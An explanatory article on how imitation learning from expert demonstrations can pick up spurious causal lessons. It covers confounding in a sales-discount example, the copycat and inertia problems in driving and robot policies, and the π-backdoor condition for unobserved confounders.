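# How learning from expert demonstrations can teach AI the wrong lessons about what causes success

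## What a record of expert behaviour shows and what it leaves out

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an AI system learns a skill from records of people performing it. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to do than to describe, such as judging how firmly to hold a wet cup. The idea goes back at least to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964, and developers now apply it to robot arms, driving software and language models.

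Records of expert behaviour contain situations, actions and sometimes results, in the order they occurred, but not the reasons for the actions. Someone who listens to a good salesperson for a month will notice many habits, only some of which help make sales. An AI system trained on the same month of calls is in much the same position, and usually nobody has asked the salesperson which habits matter.

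### How a system learns from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions an expert took in them. The learner is the AI system trained on the demonstrations, and it acquires a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation. The simplest way to learn a policy is behaviour cloning, in which the learner predicts what the expert did in each recorded situation and the training procedure adjusts the learner's parameters to improve the predictions.

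"Better" has an exact meaning here. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the usual loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L(θ) = −E[ log π(a | h, g) ]

Here h is the history the learner has seen, g is the task, a is the action the expert took, and π(a | h, g) is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, gives to that action. E is the average over all the demonstrations. If the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.8, that moment adds about 0.22 to the total before averaging; if it gave only 0.1, the moment adds about 2.3. The formula has no term for how things turned out, so a brilliant move and a pointless one count the same way if the expert made both.

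Human judgement also enters training through reward models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that engineers fit these models to people's comparisons between two outputs, so that the preferred output gets the higher score. Engineers then train the policy to earn high scores. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the standard recipe for language models, in which this step follows a first stage of training on demonstrations.

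Once a cloned policy starts to act, its own actions determine what it sees next. A robot that closes its gripper slightly off centre leaves the cup at an angle no demonstrator ever produced. The policy is less accurate in this unfamiliar position, so its next move strays further and the errors compound. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) traces this process step by step. A difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets in use is called distribution shift.

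Distribution shift also turns harmless correlations into harmful ones. While the expert is in charge, a feature that merely accompanies the expert's action predicts it as well as the feature that prompts it. Once conditions change, one feature can appear without the other. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about cloned policies that predict very well in training but prove brittle afterwards. Researchers call the underlying fault causal confusion, which *GABRIL* (2025) describes as relying on features that predict the expert's actions without causing them.

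### Observing a discount and setting one

Suppose a firm has recorded 1,000 sales calls and wants an AI system to make its calls from now on. Sellers offered a discount in 500 of the recorded calls, and 170 of those (34%) ended in a sale. They offered no discount in the other 500, and 80 of those (16%) ended in a sale. Discounts appear to close sales, which suggests that the system should offer plenty of them.

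Firms do build such systems. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) started from roughly 1,000 recorded calls, separated top sellers from average ones, and studied about 40 high-performing calls in depth. They used these calls to write a playbook for a language model and only lightly fine-tuned the model, so the method was not strictly behaviour cloning. Following the playbook, the agent answers price objections by stressing long-term value and mentioning promotions. Seven evaluators then scored test calls with scripted customers on 22 criteria that the team had drawn up with the company's sales trainers. The scores therefore measure how much the agent sounds like a good seller, but they don't show whether mentioning a promotion wins a real customer.

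A causal diagram helps to state precisely what the record leaves open. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. Intervening means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes. On the diagram, this deletes every arrow pointing into that variable, because its usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves the other arrows unchanged.

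The same distinction appears in the notation, where p(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases where x happened to occur, and p(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if somebody makes x occur in every case. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. The gauge reading is an excellent guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing it to zero doesn't change that pressure.

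The two probabilities can differ greatly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who always knows which is which. In a record of the expert's choices, the chosen box always contains the prize, so p(prize | box 1) = 1. A learner that doesn't know where the prize is will find it in box 1 half the time, so p(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2. If the learner treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it will predict a prize every time.

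The sales firm's record shows that p(sale | discount) is 34%. But the firm needs p(sale | do(discount)), the share of calls that would close if it offered everyone a discount, and the record alone does not show that.

### Four explanations of the same calls

Suppose first that sales depend only on customer size, and the discount has no effect. Half the calls go to large customers, and sellers offer a discount to 80% of them, perhaps out of courtesy to important accounts. Large customers buy 40% of the time, with or without a discount. The other half go to small customers, who are offered a discount 20% of the time and buy 10% of the time, also with or without one.

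| | Discount offered | No discount |
|---|---|---|
| Large customers | 400 calls, 160 sales (40%) | 100 calls, 40 sales (40%) |
| Small customers | 100 calls, 10 sales (10%) | 400 calls, 40 sales (10%) |
| All customers | 500 calls, 170 sales (34%) | 500 calls, 80 sales (16%) |

The discount makes no difference to sales among large customers or among small ones. The 18-point gap appears only in the bottom row, because the discounted calls and the rest have different mixes of customers. Large customers make up 80% of the discounted calls, which gives 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. They make up 20% of the rest, which gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. Half the customers on the firm's whole list are large and half are small, so sales would come to 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% whether the firm gave everybody a discount or nobody.

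Customer size is a confounder in this story, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Kaddour and colleagues describe a medical case in which a confounder misleads in the opposite direction. A doctor gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. The treatments work equally well, but the expensive ones look harmful in the records.

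If the firm recorded each customer's size and knows that size is the only common influence, it can do the calculation above and find that the true effect is zero. Statisticians call such an effect "identified", meaning that unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. If nobody recorded customer size, the firm has only the bottom row, and more calls of the same kind will only make its estimates of the two rates, 34% and 16%, more precise.

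That bottom row has at least three other possible origins.

The discount may really work. Sellers offer it on half their calls for reasons unrelated to the customer, and it raises the chance of a sale from 16% to 34%.

Or the discount may come too late to matter. Suppose 250 of 1,000 customers decide to buy before anyone mentions a discount. Sellers sense this and offer a discount to 170 of them, but also to 330 of the 750 who will not buy. This is reverse causation, because the customer's decision to buy prompts the discount.

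The archive may instead be incomplete. Suppose sellers made about 1,560 calls, offered a discount on about 1,060 of them, and closed 16% of calls whether or not they offered one. A supervisor then kept the calls that looked good and deleted about 560 in which a seller had offered a discount and still lost the sale. That leaves 500 discounted calls with 170 sales, and the discount looks effective because most of its failures are gone. This is a selection effect. A stricter supervisor who kept only closed sales would leave no failures for comparison.

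| Explanation | Sales in the record, with and without a discount | Sales if every customer gets a discount | Sales if no customer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discount causes the sale | 34% and 16% | 34% | 16% |
| The buyer is already agreeing | 34% and 16% | 25% | 25% |
| Large customers get discounts and buy anyway | 34% and 16% | 25% | 25% |
| Someone saved only the good calls | 34% and 16% | 16% | 16% |

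If a firm believes the top line but one of the others is true, it will expect 340 sales from its next 1,000 calls and get 250 or 160. It will also have paid for 1,000 discounts.

### Why the expert acted and why the expert succeeded

In the sales calls, it is easy to confuse the question of what made the seller offer a discount with the question of what made the customer buy. Both are questions about interventions, but on different variables.

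To learn what causes the seller's actions, one would change a feature of the situation, x, and watch which action, a, the seller takes. This measures p(a | do(x)), which can differ from p(a | x), the share of cases with feature x in which the seller took that action. To learn how the seller's actions affect the customer, one would change the action and watch the result, y, which measures p(y | do(a)). *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses "causal misidentification" to mean a mistake about the causes of the expert's actions, and a learner can avoid that mistake but still not know which actions were worth taking.

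In the customer-size example, the seller decides whether to offer a discount by the customer's size, and a learner that has worked this out can copy the seller perfectly. On the same customers, it will close 25% of its calls and give away 500 discounts in every 1,000 calls for no return, exactly as the seller did. It can do this without knowing how a discount affects the customer's behaviour.

A record of expert behaviour is enough for some purposes. A firm that only wants to match its present salespeople, on the same sort of calls and with the same information, can tolerate some wasted effort and doesn't need to know what closes a sale. The record is not enough if the firm wants to do better than its salespeople, reduce what they do to a few rules, or let the system decide how often to use a move that looked successful. Each of these changes the actions taken, so the results depend on p(y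 | do(a)), the probability of outcome y when action a is set by intervention.

A deployed system gives some support to the relaxed view. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an assistant that suggests replies to customer-support staff. Its developers fine-tuned a language model on conversations labelled with their outcomes, marked the ones handled by top performers, and designed the tool to find patterns that predict a quick resolution. For instance, it learned to associate phrases such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" with good outcomes. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average across 5,172 staff, and by about 30% among the less skilled and less experienced.

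So a system built on associations can be useful. But the result measures the effect of the whole system, including its links to technical documents and its further training towards empathetic replies, so we can't tell from it whether the cheerful phrase ever helped anyone. Staff may write it more often when they can see that the problem is easy. Conditions were also more favourable than in the sales example, because the firm assigned chats to whoever was free, so top performers did not get the easy customers, and staff could ignore any suggestion that seemed wrong. The most skilled workers gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

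### Why accuracy on held-out demonstrations cannot decide

Engineers normally check a model on held-out demonstrations, which are examples they set aside before training. This is a good way to detect memorisation, but a poor way to tell whether the model has learned what causes success, because the held-out calls come from the same sellers, customers and supervisor's archive as the training calls.

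A model that forecasts sales from discounts has the same best possible forecast under all four explanations, 34% with a discount and 16% without, and earns the same score on held-out calls. A cloned policy has a similar limitation, because its score depends only on what sellers do and not on how much their actions help sales. If the policy sees the size of the customer and predicts a discount for every large customer and none for the small ones, it will match the seller on 80% of held-out calls. If the discount doubled sales to large customers instead of being useless, and sellers behaved as before, the policy would still match them on 80% of calls.

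High accuracy on held-out demonstrations doesn't guarantee that a policy has learned even what causes the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues trained two policies on the same demonstrations of the video game Pong, one with the ordinary screen and one with a small symbol added to show the expert's previous move. The policy with the symbol had lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored lower when it played. The paper gives a similar example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes.

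A larger network does not solve the problem. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved that for almost every system (all but a set of measure zero), some neural model reproduces the observed data exactly but gives wrong answers about interventions. Their model class can represent the true system perfectly, but nothing in the data favours that representation over the others that fit equally well. Narrowing the choice requires an outside assumption, such as a causal diagram. They also give an algorithm that decides whether a given diagram is enough to determine the effect in question.

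The diagram has to come from knowledge of the business, because different diagrams can fit the data equally well. In an example that Kaddour and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a farmer's records fit a diagram in which slippery pavement influences the rain just as well as they fit one in which rain makes the pavement slippery. People reject the first diagram because of what they already know about rain.

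A sales manager also has this kind of knowledge and can get more. If the firm tossed a coin to decide who gets a discount and recorded every call, it would see sale rates of 34% with a discount and 16% without if discounts work, and equal rates if they don't. Equal rates of 16% would suggest that failures were missing from the old archive. Equal rates of 25% would leave two possible explanations for the pattern in the archive. Either buyers had already agreed when they were offered the discount, or the discounts went to large customers who were going to buy anyway. To tell which, the firm would need to know how big each customer was or when in the call the buyer decided.

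## When the effect of an action is mistaken for its cause

The sales firm risked mistaking the discount for the cause of the customer's decision to buy, when it was an effect. Recordings of driving or robot movement create the same risk of error, called reverse causation, in almost every frame, because each action changes what the sensors pick up next. When a driver brakes, the car slows, and the next camera image and speed reading both show it. Drivers also usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a trace of the last action predicts the next action very well without causing it.

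Suppose 20 people step into the road during a 1,000-frame drive, and each stays for ten frames. The driver brakes whenever someone is in the road and at no other time. A dashboard lamp shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier, so it turns on and off one frame late.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the road (driver brakes) | 180 frames | 20 frames |
| Road clear (driver does not brake) | 20 frames | 780 frames |

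The driver brakes in 180 of the 200 frames with the lamp on, so p(brake | lamp on) is 90%. If a mechanic wired the lamp to stay on, the driver would still brake in only 200 of the 1,000 frames, so p(brake | do(lamp on)) is 20%. A policy that ignores the road and brakes whenever the lamp is on matches the driver in 960 of the 1,000 frames. All 40 errors occur when the driver starts or stops braking. Once this policy drives the car, the lamp shows the policy's own last action. The lamp is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake, the lamp stays off, and the car doesn't stop for any of the 20 people.

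Letting the policy see the road may not help. Suppose its vision misses 5% of the people in the road and wrongly detects a person in 5% of the frames without one. In the 800 frames with the lamp off, it will detect 19 of the 20 people in the road and 39 people who aren't there. Only 19 of those 58 detections are right, so even when the policy detects a person, the driver is probably not braking. When the lamp is on, the policy does better to follow its vision. A policy that follows its vision when the lamp is on and never brakes when it is off matches the driver in 970 frames, against 950 for a policy that relies on vision alone. Training will favour the first policy, which never starts to brake because it brakes only when the lamp is already on.

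### The dashboard lamp and the planted symbol

The lamp example comes from a 2019 thought experiment by de Haan and colleagues. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but one sees the windscreen and dashboard, while the other sees the same view with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the second network drives better on the road, even though it has less information.

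Three earlier driving projects, the oldest from 2006, had also found that policies drove worse when given information about the past. De Haan and colleagues explained this with a causal diagram. In it, the previous situation and action influence both the expert's next action and every feature of the present situation, including features the expert ignores. The ignored features are therefore correlated with the expert's actions in the demonstrations. This correlation changes when the learner takes over and chooses the actions itself.

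The experiments tested the idea on five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by trial and error. In one condition, the learner received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. In the other, it received random noise instead of the number, or the screen without the symbol. The networks in both conditions had the same design and trained on the same demonstrations, and all reached almost zero error on held-out examples.

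Policies trained without the previous action as an input scored closer to the expert as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that had this input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. Because the experimenters added the misleading input themselves, these results show that the error can happen but give little evidence of how common it is in ordinary data.

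An experiment by Wang and colleagues used ordinary data from Grand Theft Auto V, a video game with near-photorealistic graphics. The policies drove from overhead images, with or without a record of the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (prediction error on held-out data) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
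| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Adding past positions to the model's input improved its predictions on held-out data but roughly halved the distance driven. Memorisation of the training data doesn't explain this, because it would have made those predictions worse. However, the ranges for collisions with and without history overlap heavily, and past positions contain much more information than the last action. The experiment shows better prediction alongside worse driving in a realistic setting, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

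### Choosing the inputs by trial

A standard test can be used to look for a planted feature in the recordings. It drops any feature that adds no information about the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar. On their own, the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the planted feature carried 0.654. Given the previous situation and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would have dropped all three. The previous position, speed and action determine the car's present position and speed exactly, so the present readings add nothing. Many real systems are at least partly predictable in the same way.

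Their remedy therefore uses trials. It starts from a list of n separate features and treats each one as either a cause of the expert's action or irrelevant, which gives 2ⁿ possible subsets of causes. MountainCar has three features (position, speed and the deliberately added previous action), so it has eight subsets. The researchers train one network for all eight subsets instead of a separate policy for each. At each training step, they pick a subset at random, set the other features to zero and give the network a list of those that remain. The network learns to predict the expert's action from whichever features it receives, so after training it can act as any of the eight policies.

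The next stage chooses among the subsets in one of two ways. With trial runs, the policy for a subset plays a whole episode, and the total reward is the subset's score. With expert queries, the system collects the situations where the policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do in them, and gives high scores to the subsets whose policies agree with the expert's answers.

Trying every subset soon becomes impossible. The Pong screen took 30 features to describe, which makes more than a billion subsets. The method therefore assumes that each feature raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. It estimates those 30 amounts with a linear regression on the trials so far, and favours subsets with high estimated scores in later trials.

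Expert queries give evidence about what causes the expert's actions, while the rewards from trial runs show which inputs help a policy succeed. A feature that improves the score would therefore pass a trial run even if the expert ignored it.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the researchers used trial runs to identify the right features, and within tens of episodes scores were close to those of policies trained without the previous action. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Including the previous action made no significant difference to that method's performance. It compares the learner's behaviour in use with the expert's, so a policy that never brakes would presumably stand out. In Pong, the researchers replaced the features their own method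 had rejected with random values and redrew the screen. Only the symbol changed, while the ball and paddles stayed in place.

The remedy has limits. It needs features that are already separate, and on the Atari games another network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's three features so that each number mixed real causes with the planted one, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries (closer to zero is better). Expert queries did not help on the Atari games, which the researchers attribute to agreement with an expert being an imperfect stand-in for scoring well. Trial runs need a score and a safe place to fail, so they suit a simulator better than a public road.

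### Copycats and cars that will not start

Two successive camera images often reveal a robot's last action, even though neither image shows it explicitly. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car waiting at a red light in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action matches the driver in every frame except the one where the driver responds to the green light, but a car that follows this policy never moves. They call this the copycat problem. They expect it wherever an expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out past actions from what it sees.

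To look for this problem, the researchers trained imitators to copy experts controlling six simulated bodies, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. The imitators saw joint positions at two successive moments but no velocities or outside forces. The researchers then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, it predicted the imitators' actions more accurately than the experts', with errors about 3 to 38 times smaller. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some of the two-legged "half-cheetahs" never started moving.

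The scores complicate the idea that history does harm.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |

Giving the clones a second observation raised their average score in five of six tasks, because the history let them work out how fast they were moving. But they also copied their own previous actions and gained much less than they could have.

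The remedy in the table adds an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its inputs. Training rewards the policy when the adversary fails. The adversary also receives the next action, because the two actions have a lot in common and removing everything about the previous one would remove too much. Training therefore pushes the policy to discard only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't share. The full version also adds a penalty for keeping more information in the summary than the policy needs.

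On Hopper, the adversary alone raised the score from 293 to 683, while the policy's test error in predicting the expert's next action rose more than tenfold. An engineer choosing between the two policies by test error would have picked the worse one. But on camera images, Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement. They also tried the subset search of de Haan and colleagues with 100 interactions. It scored below plain cloning on all four tasks where it could run, and Wen and colleagues think it failed to separate the features.

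A driving policy can mistake a car's low speed, which results from not accelerating, for a reason not to accelerate. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in a simulated town on a single camera image, the car's speed and a direction such as "take the next right". A stationary car in the recordings nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, so the policies learned to connect low speed with not accelerating. The policies stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which the researchers named the inertia problem. The researchers attributed a failure to inertia if the car sat still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew as they increased the training data from 2 hours of driving to 100.

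The researchers had to keep the speed reading because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is going. They trained the network to also predict the speed from the image, to push it towards visual cues such as traffic lights and free road. In a new town with new weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to start moving. Retraining the same network from a different random starting point could change its success rate by up to 42% in dense traffic, so only the gain on empty streets looks secure.

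### A causal mistake or a failure of prediction

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree that policies learn to rely heavily on their own past actions, but they deny that this is a causal mistake. The experiments of de Haan and colleagues record both the previous situation and the previous action, so no hidden confounder distorts the data. With unlimited data covering every situation, plain behaviour cloning would recover the expert's policy.

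In the dashboard example, the lamp is misleading on its own, but the table of 1,000 frames also records whether a person is in the road. The driver brakes when someone is there and doesn't when the road is clear, whether the lamp is on or off. A learner with perfect vision and enough frames for all four combinations of lamp and road would find that the lamp makes no difference.

They attribute the problem to ordinary prediction errors. The policy is wrong only occasionally, but its mistakes affect its next inputs and lead to more mistakes. They call this distribution shift driven by feedback. If the policy disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the steps in the demonstrations, then in a run of T steps in use, the number of disagreements can grow to T²ε in the worst case. With an error rate of 1%, a policy could therefore be wrong on every step of a 100-step run.

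"Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" distinguishes three regimes by how severe the problem is. In the easy regime, the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly, and enough data will reduce ε to zero. In the hard regime, it can't, and the learner also strays into situations the expert never visited. The T²ε bound then applies, and the only remedy is to query the expert again, as DAgger does when it asks for the right action in situations the learner has reached.

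The "Goldilocks" regime lies in between. The network is imperfect, but the expert visits every situation now and then, so the learner encounters each one at most C times as often as the expert did. The bound becomes TCε, or 5 wrong steps out of 100 if C is 5. Spencer and colleagues propose reducing this to about Tε, or 1 wrong step, by running the learner in a simulator and giving more weight to demonstrations that resemble the situations it encounters. This requires no further help from the expert, but the weights have to be accurate.

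Spencer and colleagues cloned each expert from 25 recorded runs. The clones scored −107.8 on MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper against 3,554. They conclude that the usual benchmarks are too easy to show errors compounding, and report that better optimisation and different networks also improved the weak results of de Haan and colleagues. But the scores they print are for the standard tasks, on which de Haan's clones also approached the expert when they didn't see the previous action. The scores therefore don't settle whether cloning copes when the previous action is added to the input.

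The other cases give their account mixed support. Some policies with the planted feature caught up when given many more demonstrations, as the account predicts. Codevilla's cars stalled more often with more data, but this is weak evidence against it, because all the driving took place in one small town and more hours added little variety. The expert was also a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, while the learner had one camera. Spencer and colleagues concede that when the expert responds to something missing from the record, cloning can fail even with unlimited data.

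Imperfect vision also matters. In the dashboard example with 5% of frames misread, the best predictor never starts to brake, and a million more frames of the same kind wouldn't change that. Spencer and colleagues are right that a learner with full information and unlimited data has no causal puzzle to solve, but no robot is in that position. A robot with a mediocre camera benefits from knowing which of its inputs are effects of its own actions. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) lists the copycat problem and feedback-driven shift as variations of one problem, which seems fair as a description of the mechanism.

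The disagreement still matters in practice. An engineer should remove the input if it is misleading, but if the fault is a mismatch between training and use, the engineer should keep the input and correct the mismatch. Removing the dashboard lamp from the input does no harm, but a car that receives one image at a time needs its speed reading.

### History in current robot policies

Robot developers now often use diffusion policies, which refine random noise in steps into a short sequence of movements. They also use vision-language-action models, which build on a network already trained on images and text. Many of these systems receive only current observations or a very short history, partly because of the older results. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the danger depends heavily on the type of policy and the amount of data.

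Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, repeated the copycat test on newer systems. They measured the error in predicting the expert's next action from the previous one, then divided it by the same error for the policy, so a ratio above 1 indicates copying. Older policies, which output a single best guess, scored above 1. Diffusion policies scored far below 1, and their actions depended on the past 10 to 100 times less than the expert's did. Yet only the diffusion policies clearly did worse when given history. Training them to reproduce their past actions along with future ones, which might seem to encourage copying, improved their success rate by more than 60% on average across six simulated tasks. A low ratio might partly reflect jerky movement, but copying can't explain why these policies failed.

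In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies and found history less harmful than earlier work had suggested. In a simple lifting task, a longer history did not hurt performance with any amount of data. In two harder tasks it did when demonstrations were scarce, but the harm shrank as demonstrations were added. The network design used by Torne and colleagues performed badly in general, which may explain part of their result. When long-history policies failed at tasks that required memory, it was mostly because they failed to handle the object. Policies that handled it successfully usually remembered where it had to go. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the policies fit a small dataset too closely and then drift away from it in use, much as Spencer and colleagues would predict.

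In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) also attribute the problem to a lack of variety in the recorded histories. One of their simulated robots had to enter a seven-digit code, so it had to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. When they trained the network to report that number, it became more accurate on expert recordings, but on the robot's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and success at the task fell from 56% to 19%. The count was the right variable to track, but the network learned it from too narrow a set of histories, so its estimates became misleading. Their solution is to show the policy only a few key moments, such as each button press, so that a clumsy attempt and a smooth one look alike. In tests on real robots, this gave success rates 70% higher than the best alternative.

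Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing the image-processing part of the network after training it on short histories did substantial harm, but Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing usually helped.

Large-scale pretraining seems to offer some protection. In *ContextVLA*, Jang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several policies on one manipulation task with either one image or eight. A diffusion policy did much worse with eight, but two vision-language-action models, π0 and GR00T N1.5, did not. The researchers varied which parts of the network started out pretrained and traced the difference to the vision-language model. When they compressed the earlier images into a single summary, π0's average success rate rose from 41.8% to 56.2% on a set of four simulated tasks, and from 25% to 65% on a real task of picking up and placing an object twice. *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026)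 generates each new movement from the robot's past actions instead of from random noise. It reports better robustness to visual disturbances, the opposite of what one would expect from the copycat account.

The older problem persists when a policy receives its own motion directly as an input. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) finds that driving systems still use the car's own speed and movement as a shortcut instead of interpreting the scene ahead. If one such cue is removed, the policy may simply switch to another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone policy copied its last velocity command, and when the researchers withheld the command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead.

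For robot arms, the corresponding input is the arm's reading of its own position, and the results conflict. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that policies with this input followed the training paths too closely. Removing it raised success from 0% to 85% when the researchers changed the height of the workspace, and from 6% to 64% when they shifted things sideways. Those robots had wide-angle wrist cameras that kept everything relevant in view. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) finds that a single reading works best when it enters through the vision-language model, while a short ordered history of readings works most reliably when it goes to the part that generates actions.

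*Let It Be Simple* (2026) found that removal had the opposite effect. Without the arm's reading, success fell from 99.6% to 18.2% on one set of tasks and from 85.2% to 2.0% on a set of long tasks, although the policy still tracked recorded demonstrations as accurately as before. The researchers then restored the exact scene from failed runs, just before or during the grasp, and let each policy continue from there. The policy with the reading rescued more than 90% of the runs, while the policy without it rescued 5.6%. In that system, the robot needed the trace of past actions, and a test on recordings alone would not have shown this.

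## When the expert acts on information the learner cannot see

Spencer and colleagues defend behaviour cloning on the condition that the record contains everything the expert responded to, but it often doesn't. A driver hears a horn that no camera records, a support agent hears irritation that a transcript leaves out, and users who choose between two answers may have aims they never state. If such missing information affects both the expert's actions and the outcome, it is a confounder that only the expert can observe.

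More demonstrations do not solve this problem. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drone footage of a motorway, which shows each car's position and speed but not the tail lights that drivers react to. Suppose 1,000 frames look identical from above, but the car in front has its brake lights on in 200 of them, and the driver behind slows down only in those 200. A learner trained on the footage finds that drivers in this position slow down 20% of the time. If it slows down at random in 20% of frames, it will slow down in about 40 of the 200 frames where it should and about 160 of the 800 where it shouldn't. If it always takes the more common action, it will never slow down. A million more frames would only make the 20% estimate more precise.

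In Zhang and colleagues' toy model, the driver always chooses correctly, but a clone that has learned the driver's behaviour perfectly, given what the drone can see, does so half the time.

### When copying still works

Missing information does not always matter. Suppose the driver also slows down whenever a favourite song comes on the radio, and the song has nothing to do with the traffic. A learner that slows down just as often, but at random, will get the same results on average.

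The learner may also be able to infer the missing fact from what it can see. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner that has no microphone. Whether a horn sounds depends on the positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side. A learner with cameras showing all three can reproduce the driver's choices exactly, but without the side camera, no policy does better than chance.

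Zhang and colleagues proved a condition that covers both cases. The learner needs a set of recorded variables, all settled before the action, that accounts for every link between the expert's action and the outcome except the action's own effect. They call this the π-backdoor condition, after the backdoor criterion in causal statistics and π, the usual symbol for a policy.

To state it formally, let A be the action, Y the outcome and Z the set of recorded variables. Draw the causal diagram and delete every arrow that leaves A. The action can't influence anything in this altered diagram, so any association that remains between A and Y must come from somewhere else. Z meets the condition if

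(A ⊥ Y | Z) in the altered diagram,

which means that A and Y are independent once Z is known. To check this, trace every path between A and Y, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing a common cause, or a variable in the middle of a chain, closes the path that runs through it. The rule reverses at a collider, a variable with two arrows of the path pointing into it. A path through a collider is closed to begin with, and knowing the collider opens it.

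In the motorway example, Z is what the drone sees and L is the brake light. Both influence the driver's action A and the outcome Y. Knowing Z closes the path A ← Z → Y, but A ← L → Y stays open because nobody recorded L. If L is the song instead, it has no arrow to Y, so the second path doesn't exist and Z meets the condition.

A short calculation shows why cloning then works. If the learner follows policy π, the probability of outcome y is

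p(y | do(π)) = Σ p(z) π(a | z) p(y | do(a), z),

summed over all values of z and a. When Z meets the condition, p(y | do(a), z) equals p(y | a, z). Cloning sets π(a | z) to p(a | z), the expert's own frequencies. The sum becomes Σ p(z) p(a | z) p(y | a, z), which is p(y), the expert's own results. Nobody has to record y for this to hold, which is convenient because most demonstrations come without a score.

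If no set of variables meets the condition, the diagram alone can't guarantee a policy that matches the expert, but the recorded probabilities sometimes help. When the action affects the outcome only through a later variable in the data, and the data determine how the action affects that variable, the learner can look for a policy that gives the variable the same distribution it had for the expert. In Zhang and colleagues' test with images of digits, the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of outcomes was 0.06 with this method and 0.19 with plain cloning. If this method fails too, the learner can at best find a range of possible results.

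When the learner takes several actions in a row, a mistake in the first changes the situation it faces in the second. Kumor and colleagues therefore check the actions from last to first, each time assuming the learner has already taken over the later ones. An early action that the learner can't copy may be harmless if a later action overrides it, but only if the later choice doesn't depend on anything the early mistake affected.

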